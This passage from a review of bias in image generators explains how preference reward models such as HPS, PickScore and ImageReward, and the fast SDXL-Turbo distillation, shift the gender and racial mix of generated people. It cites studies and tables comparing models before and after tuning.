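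Esser and colleagues, who developed SD 3, did tune it on human preferences. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of images so that the one people chose becomes more likely and the other less likely. They kept the original weights and trained small add-on matrices, for 4,000 steps in the 2-billion-parameter model and 2,000 in the 8-billion-parameter model. They then compared the tuned and untuned models on 128 prompts, with about three voters per comparison, and voters preferred the tuned versions. They measured only preference, although they could have used the same models to test whether tuning changed the gender mix.

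Commercial models are even harder to examine because large companies have shared fewer details about how they build them, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) notes.

### What the reward models prefer

Preference models such as HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward are used to evaluate finished generators. Developers also use their scores to train a generator or to select the best of several images. Researchers call them reward models when they are used for training or selection.

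*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* tested five reward models with edited faces. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the models, including HPSv2.1 (0.68) and PickScore (0.64). The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, whose developers had asked raters to consider fidelity, agreement with the prompt and harmlessness, with less emphasis on personal taste.

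*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models' scores for matched images that differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest, even for prompts with unfavourable words such as "dishonest". The reward models tended to score men higher in mostly male jobs and women higher in mostly female jobs. They also favoured men in a substantial number of mostly female jobs, but did not favour women in mostly male ones. On average, 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences named an occupation. The differences were smaller when the images showed uniforms and workplaces.

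A generator tuned on such scores could strengthen the stereotype for each job. To test the scores' effect, Abdel Magid and colleagues used a method that searches for starting noise that gives a higher score, without changing the generator's weights. They applied it to SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a fast version of PixArt-α, another image generator. They began with noise that produced people from a particular group for prompts such as "a photo of a doctor".

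After the search with HPS, 89% of the images that had shown non-White people showed White people. With ImageReward, 76% did. Most images of White people still showed White people. The search with ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the images of women into images of men.

Any search might have caused part of the shift, because the generators rarely draw some of these groups by default and a disturbance could return them to their usual output. But when the team searched for lower scores, the non-White groups mostly remained, which suggests that the reward matters. The group labels are less reliable, because the team assigned them using CLIP, and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. A search that raises the HPS score could therefore change a face's label without changing its appearance as much.

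The effects differ by gender too. PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Taylor and colleagues say the older LAION-Aesthetics Predictor reproduces the male gaze of Western art.

### Counting people before and after tuning

The most complete before-and-after count comes from a study of video generation, *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tuned copies of one video generator with different reward models. Their prompts described a person doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or fishing, without specifying gender. Three vision-language models labelled the people in the videos.

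The table's first column of numbers is the reward model's average score for images of men minus its score for images of women, in standard deviations. The next two columns give shares of the people in the videos, calculated from the published scores.

| Reward model used for tuning | Preference for men | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
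| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% | Not reported |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% | Not reported |

The last two rows come closest to proving a cause. Cai and colleagues built both reward models from the same images with opposite labels, then tuned the same generator with each. The 33-point gap between the results shows that gender bias in a reward model can change who appears in the generated images.

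A reward model's gender preference predicts which gender becomes more common in the images, but the strength of that preference poorly predicts the size of the shift. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly, yet it reduced the share of men more than the reward model trained to prefer women did. Part of its effect may come from other features it rewards, such as youth or attractiveness.

Cai and colleagues also report that both HPS versions reduced the overrepresentation of White people, but this is misleading. Their published score compares each group's share with an equal split among only the groups that appeared, so the baseline rises when groups disappear. Converting the scores back to shares shows that HPSv2.1 raised the White share from 89% to 93%. After tuning with either HPS version, only White and Middle Eastern people appeared for prompts that did not name an ethnicity.

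The effect of training with HPSv2.1 can depend on what other training is used. The video generator T2V-Turbo, which combines HPSv2.1 with two video-based reward models, generated 92% men, compared with 88% for the model it was built on. The other change involving HPSv2.1 was towards women.

The nearest direct evidence on Stable Diffusion itself also points towards more female faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* reports that SD 1.5 tuned with HPSv2.1 and a CelebA model tuned with PickScore both drew younger and more female faces than before tuning. The CelebA model also often turned non-White faces White. But some of the SD 1.5 prompts stated the person's gender, so the result does not measure the gender mix for a neutral prompt, and neither experiment tested occupations.

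The same researchers also used HPSv2.1 to search for better starting noise for PixArt-α, with prompts for a plain, attractive or unattractive face. Among 300 images, 61 changed from a man to a woman and only 3 from a woman to a man. With ImageReward and occupation prompts, Abdel Magid and colleagues had found many changes from a woman to a man. "Preference tuning" is therefore too broad an explanation, because its effect depends on the reward model and the prompt. It could add women to portraits while making images of occupations more stereotyped.

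Developers can also include demographic balance in the tuning objective. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes tuning SD 2 for human preference, fairness and correct composition at the same time, and reports improvements in all three. Preference tuning can change the gender mix of a model's images, but there is no count of gender in occupation images from SDXL or SD 3 before and after such tuning.

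### SDXL-Turbo and other fast versions

SDXL-Turbo is a student model trained to imitate SDXL while generating images in only one to four steps. It was trained with adversarial distillation, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real images from generated ones while the student learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator builds on DINOv2, a network trained to extract features from images.

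*SDXL-Lightning* (2024), which presents a rival fast version, points out that this method's adversarial objective alone does not make the student follow its teacher's path from noise to image, so the student may not learn to generate everything the teacher can. For example, a student that generates convincing images of pilots may pass the discriminator even if none of the pilots are women.

SDXL-Turbo's images are less varied than SDXL's, as both Rassin and colleagues and Astolfi and colleagues found. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) traced much of the loss of variety in distilled models to the first steps of generation, which largely determine how varied the images are. Later steps mainly refine details.

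Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, compared SDXL directly with its fast versions on 32 occupation prompts, using 64 seeds for each. The table gives their results alongside the scores from Luo and colleagues. The skin-tone and colour columns show how much of the distribution moved between categories, after a correction for chance:

TV = ½ · Σ |share in fast version − share in SDXL|

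A value of 0.10 means that 10% of the images would have to change category to restore the original mix. Colour refers to the colour of objects such as cars when prompts don't specify a colour. LCM is a version distilled without a discriminator.

| Version | Added gender skew (95% interval) | Skin-tone shift | Colour shift | Luo and colleagues' score (higher is less biased) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
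| SDXL | Reference | Reference | Reference | 89.3 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.070 (0.035 to 0.113) | 0.111 | 0.254 | 87.8 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 0.001 (−0.031 to 0.039) | 0.016 | 0.060 | 85.8 |
| LCM | 0.001 (−0.030 to 0.036) | 0.038 | 0.054 | 86.9 |

SDXL-Turbo clearly added gender skew, while Lightning and LCM added almost none. The scale is probably distance from an even split, in which case Turbo's increase is 7 percentage points, about twice the rise in stereotype score from SD 1.5 to SDXL in Gupta and Brown's test. Lightning's developers also used adversarial training, but they built the discriminator from the diffusion model's own encoder and distilled in stages. The cause therefore seems to be Turbo's particular method rather than distillation, or even adversarial distillation, in general. Yin and colleagues caution that their labels come from a vision-language model and do not establish a broad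 amplification of bias.

Luo and colleagues conclude that distillation in general amplifies bias, yet they rank the three fast versions in nearly the reverse order, with Turbo closest to SDXL. Their score is not specific to gender, so Lightning's worse score does not necessarily mean more gender skew. They also found that SDXL-Turbo can produce an even gender mix for some jobs. Women made up 51% of its tennis players, but only 22% when the prompt specified South Asian players.

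Turbo's small number of steps probably doesn't explain its stronger skew. Its colour shift was almost the same at one, two and four steps, and Roos and colleagues found that using fewer steps in SD 2.1 slightly increased the share of women. Turbo also differs in resolution, producing images of at most 512 pixels, but a colour shift of similar size remained when Yin and colleagues matched the resolutions.

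Changes in image quality do not seem to explain the colour shift either. Across objects, changes in PickScore and in the aesthetic score accounted for less than 1% of its variation. Yin and colleagues did not run this comparison for gender.

Distillation cannot explain the extra skew in SDXL, because SDXL is the teacher model from which Turbo was distilled. It does matter to people who choose Turbo for speed and expect SDXL's output. When Yin and colleagues started the generation with SDXL and finished it with Turbo, Turbo's colour shift at 512 pixels fell from 0.297 to 0.160. Repeating this with the occupation prompts would show whether the extra gender skew also arises in the first steps.
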